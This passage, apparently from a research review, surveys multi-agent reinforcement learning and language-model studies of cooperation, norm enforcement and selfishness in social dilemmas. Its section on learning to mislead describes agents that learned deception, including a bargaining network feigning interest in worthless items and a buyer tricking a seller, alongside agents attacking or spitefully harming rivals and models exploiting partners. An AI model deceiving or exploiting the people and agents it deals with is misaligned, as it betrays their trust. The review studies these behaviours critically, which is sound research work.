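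When walls divided the orchard into regions, each with a single entrance, one agent could learn to guard a region before the others did and take most of the rewards. If the regions were equally good, this advantage faded as the others learned, but if one region was richer, the others never caught up. With more entrances or no walls, no agent gained this advantage.

By the end of training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that didn't, no matter how many of the others used it. But the group would have earned the most if seven of the twelve agents had refrained. The agents had thus moved from a social dilemma over apples to one over violence. Perolat and colleagues did not place their agents among strangers or in a different task, so their experiment does not show whether an agent that had learned to guard a territory would attack newcomers who posed no threat to it.

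### Agents with built-in envy and guilt

Perolat and colleagues' agents earned reward only from their own apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added a concern for fairness, using a formula that economists had developed to explain human behaviour in laboratory games:

total reward = own reward − α × (average shortfall behind others) − β × (average lead over others).

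The researchers compare α to envy and β to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, an agent that is 2 points behind each of its companions loses 10 points of total reward, while one that is 2 points ahead loses only 0.1. Because the agents picked apples at different moments, they compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

Groups of five played two games, and ordinary learners failed in both. Harvest resembles Perolat and colleagues' orchard, but the beam imposes a fine of 1 point on the shooter and 50 on the target. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply.

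Groups of guilty agents solved Cleanup: two of the five regularly cleaned, and all could eat. A guilty agent, which is penalised for being ahead, soon learns that cleaning reduces the gap because it produces apples for the others. Guilt helped much less in Harvest, where the right behaviour is to leave apples alone and the benefit to others is harder to detect.

Envy, by contrast, did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, a single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining those who took too much, but the fines consumed a large part of what the group gained.

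Guilt and envy both worked by turning a future harm into an immediate loss. When the researchers delayed the inner reward, the benefit disappeared. Guilty agents, unlike envious ones, were easy to exploit, so guilt led to cooperation in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

Hughes and colleagues then tried the same preferences in small games with buttons. Guilty agents gave away apples from their own store. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, even though this gained them no apples. Envy, which had protected the orchard, also produced something close to spite. The tasks were new, but agents could still earn the inner reward, so the behaviour was not persisting without an incentive. The experiments show what a preference for fairness does once an agent has it, but not that scarcity or teamwork would create one.

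### Mixed populations and unfamiliar partners

People differ in how much they care about others, and an agent that trains among varied companions might learn to deal with more kinds of stranger. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with populations of thirty agents, from which they drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. They described each agent's preference by an angle:

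θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

Each agent had a target angle and lost reward in proportion to its distance from that target. An agent with a 45° target avoids the penalty when everyone earns the same, and one with a 90° target avoids it when the others earn everything. The researchers call agents with a 0° target individualistic, but the formula penalizes them whenever their companions earn something, which is closer to rivalry than to indifference.

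They trained 12 populations with identical preferences and 80 with varied ones for each game. These are some of the average group returns:

| Preferences in the population | Average angle | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Identical | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Varied | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| Identical | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

The varied population at 75° earned more than three times as much in Cleanup as the uniform altruists. Variety may not explain the difference, because the two populations also had different average angles. Varied and uniform populations shared only one average, 45°, and there variety made little difference compared with the variation between runs. Perhaps agents do better in Cleanup when they keep some interest in their own apples.

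Another drawback of uniform altruism was that a few agents ended up with most of the rewards. In uniform populations, some agents often did all the helpful work and kept doing so whoever else was in the group. McKee and colleagues report that agents from varied populations developed more general policies. How varied preferences help agents deal with new partners was still under-explored three years later, according to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023).

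In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) directly tested how agents handle unfamiliar partners and places. They used four games: an orchard, a traffic problem, a shared kitchen and a team contest to capture flags. They trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 maps, then tested them on 100 new ones. In all four games, training on more maps improved performance on the new maps but usually reduced it slightly on the old ones.

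To vary the partners, they trained agents in populations of one to eight, or up to sixteen in the flag game. They measured variety by the probability that two randomly chosen agents would act differently in the same situation. They then placed agents from one population among agents from another. Larger populations tended to be more varied, but the variety improved performance in only some of the games.

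These experiments come closer than the others to the test for a value, because both the partners and the maps were new. However, they mainly measured how much reward the agents earned. An agent could earn a high reward among strangers in the orchard by cooperating with them or by exploiting them, and distinguishing the two would require also measuring how the strangers' rewards changed.

### Sharing rewards in different worlds

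Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SocialJax*, a collection of nine fast simulations, that how much a group needs to share its rewards depends on its environment. They varied how much a companion's reward was worth to an agent compared with its own. At a ratio of 0.25, an apple that a companion picks is worth a quarter as much to the agent as one it picks itself.

| Average return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
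|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gifts that grow in value | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In the simple helping game, any ratio above 1/3 makes helping worthwhile, but no single threshold applies across these environments. A ratio of 0.25 was enough in the mining game, where agents can dig up iron alone or more valuable gold together. The same ratio made almost no difference in the open orchard, but nearly tripled returns where each room had one entrance. An agent that can defend a room keeps more of what it saves, so it needs less concern for others.

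Groups in Cleanup earned nearly twice as much at a sharing ratio of 0.5 as at 1, so more sharing was not always better. When all agents receive the same reward for every apple, an agent has trouble working out which of its actions produced the reward, and it can benefit from the others' work without contributing.

The researchers also mixed agents trained on fully shared rewards with agents trained only on their own rewards. One selfish agent was enough to ruin the open orchard, because it ate the apples that the cooperative agents kept leaving to regrow. The cooperative agents still showed restraint with a selfish partner, but this may be weak evidence about their motives. They had trained only with agents that shared their rewards and may never have learned to respond to a selfish one, much as robots that evolved among clones had no way to recognise a stranger.

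The rules of those nine games never change. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the map and the hidden rules of Harvest and Cleanup, with more than 57 million possible sets of rules for each game. The players might have to discover which pair of tools removes a certain kind of waste, or at what stage of ripeness an apple is worth most. They play five rounds under the same rules, so they can use what they discover.

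Guo and colleagues tested eight language models on these games. Training agents from scratch to cope with such hidden rules remains an open problem, so the results are better evidence of how hard the games are than of what they would teach a learner. Discovering the rules often raised the models' returns but did not make them cooperate reliably. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer members of most groups did the work over the rounds. In Harvest, every group eventually used up the orchard, though five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 took much longer than the other groups.

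Five different models then played in one group, which tested how each behaved with new partners. Claude Opus 5.5 went on cleaning while two of its companions almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had among its own copies. In Harvest it gave up its restraint, noting that apples it left to regrow mostly went to others. Its cooperation therefore depended on its companions in Harvest but not in the cleaning game. This may be because an agent that cleans still gets some of the extra apples, while one that spares an apple among greedy companions usually gets nothing. Each game had only three sets of rules, and other rules might have given a different result.

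### Learning to mislead

Unlike open selfishness, such as shooting a rival or eating the last apple, deception requires an agent to act on a prediction of what another agent will conclude. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) studied deception with a simulated buyer and seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, losing 1 point for each step. The seller watches, guesses which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second purchase. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

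Suppose the orange is nine steps away and worth 9.5 to the buyer, while the apple is one step away and worth 0.5. An honest buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller concludes that the orange must be worth at least 9 and charges about that much, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. A cunning buyer eats the apple and loses 0.5. A trusting seller learns almost nothing from this, since most buyers would take a fruit that close, and charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then buys the orange for 5, for a total gain of 4.

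Alon and colleagues built a series of such agents, each with a correct model of the one below. The lowest-level buyer takes the fruit it likes, and the lowest-level seller infers the buyer's preference from that choice. The next buyer anticipates this inference and misleads the seller. The next seller expects the deception, so it ignores the choice of a very close fruit but treats a long walk as strong evidence of a preference. A still more sophisticated buyer can hardly improve on the earlier tricks. As in the theory of cheap talk, the deception works only while the receiver reasons less deeply than the sender.

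None of these agents received a reward for deceiving or distrusting. But the researchers gave them the ability to model each other's minds and use those models to plan, so the simulation shows that deceit can be the best plan for such an agent, not that an agent would discover it by trial and error. The deceit is also clearly a means to an end, because the cunning buyer chooses just as the honest one does in the final purchase, when the seller can no longer change the prices. The deceit therefore fails the test for a value, since it stops once the incentive is gone.

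*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) first trained a neural network to imitate people bargaining in ordinary language, and then trained it to get good deals. The second stage greatly improved its results. Some of the negotiators feigned interest in an item worthless to them, so that they could later appear to make a concession by giving it up.

Feigning interest fits the definition of functional deception if the other side gave up more as a result. Reward alone may not have produced the tactic, because human negotiators use such tactics and the network had started by copying them. Comparing how often it feigned interest before and after the second stage would help separate the two causes. The researchers left it to future work to test whether a strategy learned in one kind of negotiation would carry over to another.

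In *Hidden Agenda* (2022), agents had no human conversations to copy. They played a game in which a crew has tasks to complete and an impostor tries to freeze the crew members before they vote it out. The players can't use language, so they have to judge each other by what they see. With small modifications, ordinary reinforcement learners learned three stable patterns of play. In one the crew won by finishing its tasks, in another the crew won by voting out the impostor, and in the third the impostor won by eliminating all but one of the crew. Crew members also learned to stay with a partner and to vote together, as people do in similar games.

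Concealment is useful in the game, but an impostor may also win without deceiving anyone, by freezing its victims before they can react. A better measure of deception would be how much more often the impostor imitates an innocent crew member when others are watching than when it is alone. If it did so mainly in front of witnesses, researchers could then make it an ordinary crew member and test whether it still hid its actions when it had nothing to gain by it.

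## Reinforcement learning from scratch: how agents learn to follow and enforce norms

The agents in the simulated orchards shot each other to get more apples, not to uphold a norm. To follow and enforce a norm, an agent that starts with a random policy must learn to recognise an offence, reach and hit the offender, and avoid acts that will get it punished.

### The poisonous berry

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) built a world in which agents had to learn to follow and enforce norms. A fuller version appeared in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

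Each population had twelve agents, and eight of them at a time foraged together for 1,000 steps. The world contained berries of 24 colours, plentiful enough that the agents hardly competed for them. Each berry was worth 4 points, but the pink ones were poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating a pink berry, an agent gained only 1 point from each further berry. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it could not easily learn which one had caused the loss.

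Each agent could also fire a beam at another. In some populations certain berries were taboo, and an agent that ate one changed colour. The other agents could see this mark, but the offender could not. A hit removed the mark and had the following effects:

| Target | Punisher's points | Target's points | Group's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

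The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, only the poisonous berry was taboo. In the third, the poisonous berry and a harmless one were both taboo, and eating either led to the same mark. The researchers called the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

The agents learned to avoid the poison only in groups with a taboo, because punishment came sooner after the mistake than the poison's effects did. Once they had learned, these groups also earned more points in total than groups without a taboo, even after subtracting those lost through punishment.

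### Why a pointless rule helped

Agents trained with taboos first learned to stop firing at unmarked companions, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only later ate fewer taboo berries. The payoffs help to explain this order. A harmless taboo berry brings 4 points and a hit takes away 35, so an agent gains by avoiding the berry only if the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11 per cent. An agent therefore has little reason to comply until the others can punish reliably.

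Agents with two taboo berries instead of one broke the rules more often at first, which gave the others more practice in punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it has eaten, so this practice improved enforcement of both taboos. Compliance does not transfer between taboos, since an agent has to learn separately which colours to avoid, but better enforcement made each colour easier to learn. Agents with two taboos later spent less time poisoned than agents with only one, and eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total.

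The silly rule increased the group's earnings only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth. After they corrected for making ten comparisons, only the fourth and fifth remained significant.

In the 2020 version, the advantage also tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry, or a slower-acting poison. The trend was uneven, however, and the advantage was largest with eight agents. Some populations with a single taboo also went back to firing at unmarked agents, but none with two taboos did.

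If practice in punishing is the reason, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training should have spent less of the second fifth poisoned. This was clearly true of the populations with one taboo (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker among those with two (r = −0.39) and could have been due to chance.

The environment supplied the rules, marked the offenders and gave agents 15 points for each correct punishment, so the experiment does not explain where norms come from. The reward also removed the problem of second-order free riders, because an agent that left punishment to others missed out on the points. Köster and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the reward could stand for a human inclination to punish whatever the group disapproves of. Their result is therefore about how quickly agents learn to enforce and obey rules when they already have a motive to enforce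 them.

### Learning from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the rules emerge from the agents' own behaviour. Every agent could access a record of each time one agent could have hit another with its beam, and whether it did. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts from a scene whether the group would punish the agent in it. An agent that fired its beam received an extra reward if its classifier predicted punishment, and otherwise a penalty, normally twice as large.

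In one game, sixteen agents shared a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half of the agents gained twice as much from red berries as from the others, and half gained twice as much from green. The agents could replant berries in a different colour, but this took time away from eating. To do well, they had to settle on one colour and share the replanting. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and could turn grey when it ate, so the others could see who had been planting and which colour.

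Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers were more likely than groups of ordinary learners to make one colour dominant, and they earned more on average. Both fired their beams about equally often, so the improvement must have come from how the agents with classifiers used theirs. Agents with classifiers also did better in a second game, where they had to choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

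The classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment arises by chance early in training, so some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. A simplified calculation shows why such a norm can survive. Suppose growth is proportional to a colour's share of the field, agents eat whatever grows, and a favourite berry is worth 2 and any other berry 1.

| Field | Relative number of berries | Average value of a berry | Total value |
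|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of each colour | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An all-blue field is worth less than an all-red one but more than twice as much as a mixed one. A lone agent that began planting red would slow the growth of the blue berries, and the others would punish it.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after a fixed period. When they let it keep learning, the group's earnings rose early and then declined. They suggest two possible reasons. Once punishment has suppressed an act, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may no longer predict the group's disapproval. Alternatively, agents may still sometimes hit cooperative companions by accident, and the classifier may learn to recommend hitting them.

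The record of sanctions can also mislead the classifier. Agents sometimes fire for selfish reasons, such as to keep a rival away from a berry, and these shots are recorded as disapproval. If agents often take berries from rivals this way, the group could come to treat the practice as a norm.

### Paying for work that nobody would choose

Sanctions can be rewards as well as punishments. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) simulated a settlement on a grid, where each member repeatedly chose to be a forager, hunter, cleaner or soldier. Hunting brought in more food than foraging, but only if enough neighbours hunted too. Cleaners removed waste and soldiers stopped raids, which protected their neighbours' food, but neither role brought in food. Members that learned only from their own earnings all became foragers.

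The researchers then added norms that fixed how much a member in one role had to give to, or take from, a neighbour in another. Under one norm that emerged, hunters took 2.28 units from each forager next to them, and gave 0.57 to each cleaner and 0.42 to each soldier. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters could receive up to 4.56 units, while a forager in the same position could lose everything it had gathered. Groups with norms like this filled all the roles they needed and earned more than groups of altruists that tried to maximise their neighbours' payoffs.

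Yaman and colleagues' agents learned which role to take, but they did not learn to enforce the norm, because the simulation made them apply it. An evolutionary search produced the norms by making random changes and keeping those that raised the group's average payoff, minus a penalty for each extra rule. Vinitsky and colleagues did not select norms for the good of the group, which may be why some of their agents settled on blue berries. Yaman and colleagues' search still often failed in a second game, about a shared pasture. When extra rules carried a penalty, only 4 of 30 searches in one of the game's five versions, and 7 of 30 in another, found norms that prevented overgrazing.

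### Inferring norms without sanctions

Where most agents obey the rules, a newcomer may rarely see anyone punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) designed agents that learn norms by watching what others do rather than from punishment. These agents assume that everyone follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. If another agent passes up something it would normally take, they treat this as evidence of a rule against taking it.

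Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a rule against picking apples in other agents' territory. It expects an agent to pass up such apples 95 per cent of the time if the rule exists and 20 per cent of the time if it does not. Each time it sees an agent pass them up, it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. After four observations, the newcomer is 96 per cent sure of the rule.

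In the main experiment, the newcomer considered 68 possible rules, and three experienced agents followed five of them. Some were prohibitions and others were duties, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty. The newcomer learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learners like those in the berry experiment need millions. But the comparison is uneven, because Oldenburg and Tan gave their agents a list of possible rules, a model of the world and the ability to plan, while Köster and colleagues' agents started with only the pixels on a screen.

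The newcomer also came to believe in rules that nobody was following. By the end of the experiment, only about a third of the rules it accepted were real. For example, the river never became very dirty because the others kept cleaning it, so the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. It was also unsure about one real duty, that farmers must pay the cleaner in apples. The farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner, and the newcomer took this as evidence against the duty.

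Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms could outlast the agents that started them, by regularly replacing old agents with new ones. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, while duties such as cleaning the river often disappeared even when agents lived for 600. One reason is that only two of the six agents had any given role, so a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Yet cleaning the river did more for the group's welfare than leaving apples alone where they were sparse. A norm's survival may therefore depend more on how easily agents can see others following it than on how useful it is.

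Oldenburg and Tan's three agents began without any shared norms but still converged on some, many of them silly. Sanctions were unnecessary because each agent received a built-in penalty when it broke a rule it believed in. Oldenburg and Tan argue that designers can often give machines the motive to comply, so the machines only have to learn what the norms are, but this works only for agents whose motives the designer controls.

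### When copying an expert is worthwhile

Agents can learn skills from each other as well as norms. Ndousse and colleagues (2021) trained reinforcement learners to learn from experts in the same environment, with the help of an extra task that involved predicting what other agents would do. Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure how much an agent gains from an expert and how much of this remains after the expert has gone:

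score = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

A_full is the learner's performance when it can see the expert throughout, A_half when it can see the expert only at first, and A_solo when it can never see the expert. E is the expert's performance.

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, used this measure in a game similar to Minecraft, where agents gather materials, make tools and survive attacks. They counted how many of 22 achievements an agent completed:

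| | Average achievements |
|---|---|
| Expert | 15.84 |
| Learner that never saw the expert | 15.44 |
| Learner that saw the expert throughout | 14.44 |
| Learner that saw the expert for the first 50 steps | 14.68 |

These figures give a score of −0.056, with a margin of error of 0.083, so seeing the expert did not help. Adding Ndousse and colleagues' prediction task brought the score to −0.010, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

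The experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit, however, because learners did almost as well as the expert even without seeing it. If they had matched the expert in both of the other conditions, the score would still have been only 0.025, well within the margin of error. We therefore can't conclude that these agents can't learn from an expert that knows something they would not discover alone.

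Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents did not stay close enough to learn from each other. The agents stayed closer when the researchers rewarded them for it, but they completed fewer achievements, probably because they explored less and gathered fewer materials.

The agents benefited from each other's work. More than 90 per cent of the time, they used a crafting table that another agent had built, compared with the 75 per cent we would expect if each of the four agents chose tables at random. Building a second table brought no further reward, so it was often better to find an existing one. Agents can benefit in this way without intending to help each other or being able to copy each other.

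We can state roughly when copying is worthwhile. Let g be the value of a piece of knowledge and c what the learner loses by watching instead of foraging. Let s be the probability that it would discover the knowledge anyway, and q the probability that the agent it watches has this knowledge and acts on it. Watching is then worthwhile if

q(1 − s)g > c.

If g is 10 and c is 2, a learner with a perfectly reliable model should watch only if s is below 0.8. Rare skills and hidden hazards make s small. In the berry experiment, agents without taboos never discovered which berry was poisonous, so s was close to zero. People face similar hazards. Köster and colleagues mention groups in Latin America that add ash when cooking maize. This helps prevent pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, but the cooks generally cannot explain why they do it.

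The reliability of the agent being copied matters just as much. In a 2010 tournament between learning strategies, described by Ye and colleagues, the most successful strategies copied others on more than 90 per cent of turns. Copying worked because the competitors were all trying to win and usually played the best move they had found. An agent surrounded by beginners, or by rivals that benefit from misleading it, should copy less.

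### Obedience without commitment

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring a person's commitment to a norm by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. Researchers can do the same for artificial agents with the earlier test of norm-following, by observing whether they still comply where nobody can punish them.

Köster and colleagues took trained agents out of their groups, switched off learning and placed each one in an empty room with a single berry. Agents that had trained with taboos tended to leave the taboo berries alone, although nobody was there to punish them. The harmless taboo berry provides the better evidence, because the only benefit of avoiding it had been to escape punishment.

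But the agents may not have known that they were safe. During training they could see only part of the world, and an offender stayed marked until another agent hit it, so an agent that had been out of sight could still punish it later. An empty room may have looked like any other moment when nobody was nearby. The test shows that the agents' avoidance carried over to an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't show that they would have complied if they had known that nobody could punish them.

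In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), two agents played a simple social dilemma while a separate planner rewarded or punished them. The planner first rewarded cooperation. Once defection had become rare, it switched to punishing defection, which required fewer and fewer interventions. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers turned the planner off and let the agents keep learning for another 4,000.

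Cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken one or both agents went back to defecting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that mutual cooperation is stable only in Stag Hunt, where an agent does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates. The planner had helped the agents reach an outcome that their own payoffs could sustain, but it had not given them a lasting preference for cooperation. Each agent's policy was a single number, its probability of cooperating, so the planner could hardly have given it such a preference.

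A better test would switch off learning and make sure the agents know they cannot be punished. Experimenters could use one taboo to teach agents that a companion with a broken beam cannot punish anyone, then test them on a different taboo among companions whose beams are all broken. If an agent ate the second taboo berry only when all the beams were broken, its compliance the rest of the time would be out of fear. An agent that still left the berry alone might have acquired something closer to a value, provided it had understood what a broken beam means.

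Even a committed agent may follow harmful norms, since punishment can stabilise almost any rule. Learning from examples has a similar weakness. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that learn norms from children's stories could perpetuate outdated ones, because even fairly recent stories may reflect customs that people have since abandoned.

Oldenburg and Tan expect useful norms to emerge more often if agents are more strategic about which ones they follow. But an agent that can reject a pointless taboo can also reject a useful duty, such as cleaning the river, when it is inconvenient. To reject only the pointless norms, an agent would have to judge norms by their effects on the whole group and follow the useful ones even when that leaves it worse off. In these experiments, only Yaman and colleagues' evolutionary search evaluated norms by their effects on the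 group, and the agents had no part in the evaluation.

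## Language models: what social and competitive training does to them

The simulated foragers in the berry experiment began with random policies, so they had to discover even what their beams could do. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. That writing includes examples of fair sharing, tit-for-tat, haggling, lying and apologising. As a result, the model can write like a good neighbour or a swindler before it interacts with another agent, without having been rewarded for either.

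This makes a language model's behaviour harder to explain. Leibo and colleagues' programs had no earlier history, so when they shot more in a poor orchard, the orchard was a convincing cause. A language model that hoards in a poor orchard may be continuing a familiar kind of story about hoarding, and a sentence in its *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers, may make it behave quite differently. To find out what training did, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it, preferably on something other than the training task.

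### What a change of situation can do

Many studies leave the model as it is and change only its situation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put six models into four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In one-off games, the recent models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time, though it mostly free-rode in the game about a shared fund.

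The researchers then tried four changes to the rules. In the first, the same partners met repeatedly. In the second, a model met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. In the third, models could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. In the fourth, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

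| Rules | Equal mix of the six models | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earned more became more common. The same selection drove out cooperative models in the one-off game and uncooperative models under the other rules, without changing any individual model. The models mostly justified cooperating by citing their own payoff. They behaved like the trader in the earlier example, which shares because its partner will repay it.

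Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, also varied scarcity. Groups of models shared a simulated lake in which fish multiplied either slowly or quickly. Nobody told the models how their catch would affect later stocks. Each agent started with a short belief in its prompt, for example that it should preserve the lake or catch as much as possible. It then saw how some of the others had done, could punish them, and voted on a common rule.

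When fish multiplied slowly, groups of the larger models tended to last longer if they started with altruistic beliefs, while groups of the smaller models soon emptied the lake whatever their starting beliefs. When fish multiplied quickly, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too little and starved. Learning from others also had mixed effects. Groups that could neither see how others fared nor vote on a rule survived for 16 rounds on average, against 21 across all versions. But selfish groups that could vote without seeing how others fared lasted 38 rounds, perhaps because they could not see successful overfishers and imitate them.

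The model adapted only through its prompts, so a fresh copy without the record of what had happened at the lake would have shown none of these changes.

A habit that looks generous can also be little more than a response to the instructions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability p. Players who each contribute an equal share of the 120 keep 20 units, while players in a group that contributes nothing keep 40(1 − p) each on average. The group therefore does best to contribute nothing if p is below 1/2 and 20 each if p is above 1/2.

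Four of the five models tested paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target half the time when the risk was 90 per cent and never when it was 10 per cent. Four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero. Those payments help nobody, so neither caution nor kindness explains them. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18 units at zero risk, but it paid only 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own final cash mattered.

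Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents imitated higher earners. In a population of six, all playing the same game, selection most favoured Qwen3-235B, which often stopped paying in the last round and so made the group miss its target. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups in such a population would reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if models were picked at random. With 30 agents, selection favoured a model that paid exactly its share, at least when the risk was moderate or high. This fits the earlier result that relative scoring rewards harm only in small groups.

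None of these experiments trained the models, so they could not have given them new values. They show which existing dispositions a situation brings out. Those dispositions differ between models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) gave models from three companies identical prompts in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Google's exploited cooperative partners, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was ruinous, and Anthropic's was the most forgiving. The study ran each tournament only once, but these differences suggest that training matters as well as the prompt.

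### Cooperation before and after ordinary training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate good answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. They then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Both stages may affect how the model treats other agents, although neither normally involves any.

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of seven model families saved after each stage of training. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. The table shows average results across six games in which players choose whether to cooperate.

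| Version | Change in cooperation with the longer record | Families in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | −1 point | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8 points | 7 of 7 |
| After further training on preferences or rewards | −11 points | 7 of 7 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that one refusal may provoke another, as happens between two tit-for-tat players after a single mistake. The problem would be worse if old refusals remained visible.

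The trained versions also cooperated less overall when they saw the longer record. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, the pretrained versions contributed 60 per cent of the time when each unit returned 0.8 to every player and 57 per cent when it returned only 0.4. After the final stage of training, they contributed 42 and 31 per cent of the time. Some of the pretrained models' generosity may therefore come from barely responding to what a contribution returns. A model like this will keep contributing when others would stop, so training that makes it follow the rules more closely could lower cooperation without making it more selfish.

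A model's behaviour in a single decision poorly predicted its behaviour over time. In one-off versions of the shared-fund game, the final models contributed about 9 percentage points more often than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but in repeated play with the longer record, they contributed about 1 percentage point less often.

Liu and colleagues ran something close to the earlier test for a value. They gave models the same past record and told them either that this was the last round or that another was 99 per cent likely. In the shared-fund game, this made almost no difference. Averaged over all stages, models contributed 74 per cent of the time in the last round and 73 per cent otherwise, even though a contribution in the last round cannot earn repayment. The models could use the information, since cooperation in a game about restraint with a shared resource rose from 44 to 59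 per cent when more rounds were likely. But Huynh and colleagues' models paid even when nobody benefited, so contributing in the last round may be a similar default. An experimenter could distinguish a value from a default by making contributions useless to the other players and seeing whether the models stopped contributing.

Training models to reason at length before they answer may also lower cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a shared-fund game. Each copy received 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally. Players could join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other. The prompt gave them no goal. In this table, free riders are players that contributed at most 5 tokens.

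| Model | Trained to reason at length | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.6 | 30% |

The reasoning models contributed less, but they also differ from the others in their size, data and other training. The three reasoning settings of o3-mini are more comparable. Contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, although free riding was also most common at the highest setting. Tewolde and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning itself may not reduce cooperation, because recent models defected in one-off games whether or not they reasoned at length. To explain this, they speculate that developers now train nearly all models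 on text that reasoning models wrote. However, their prompt told models to maximise their own points, so much of the defection may have come from following that instruction.

### Unseen help, and a score that made it unnecessary

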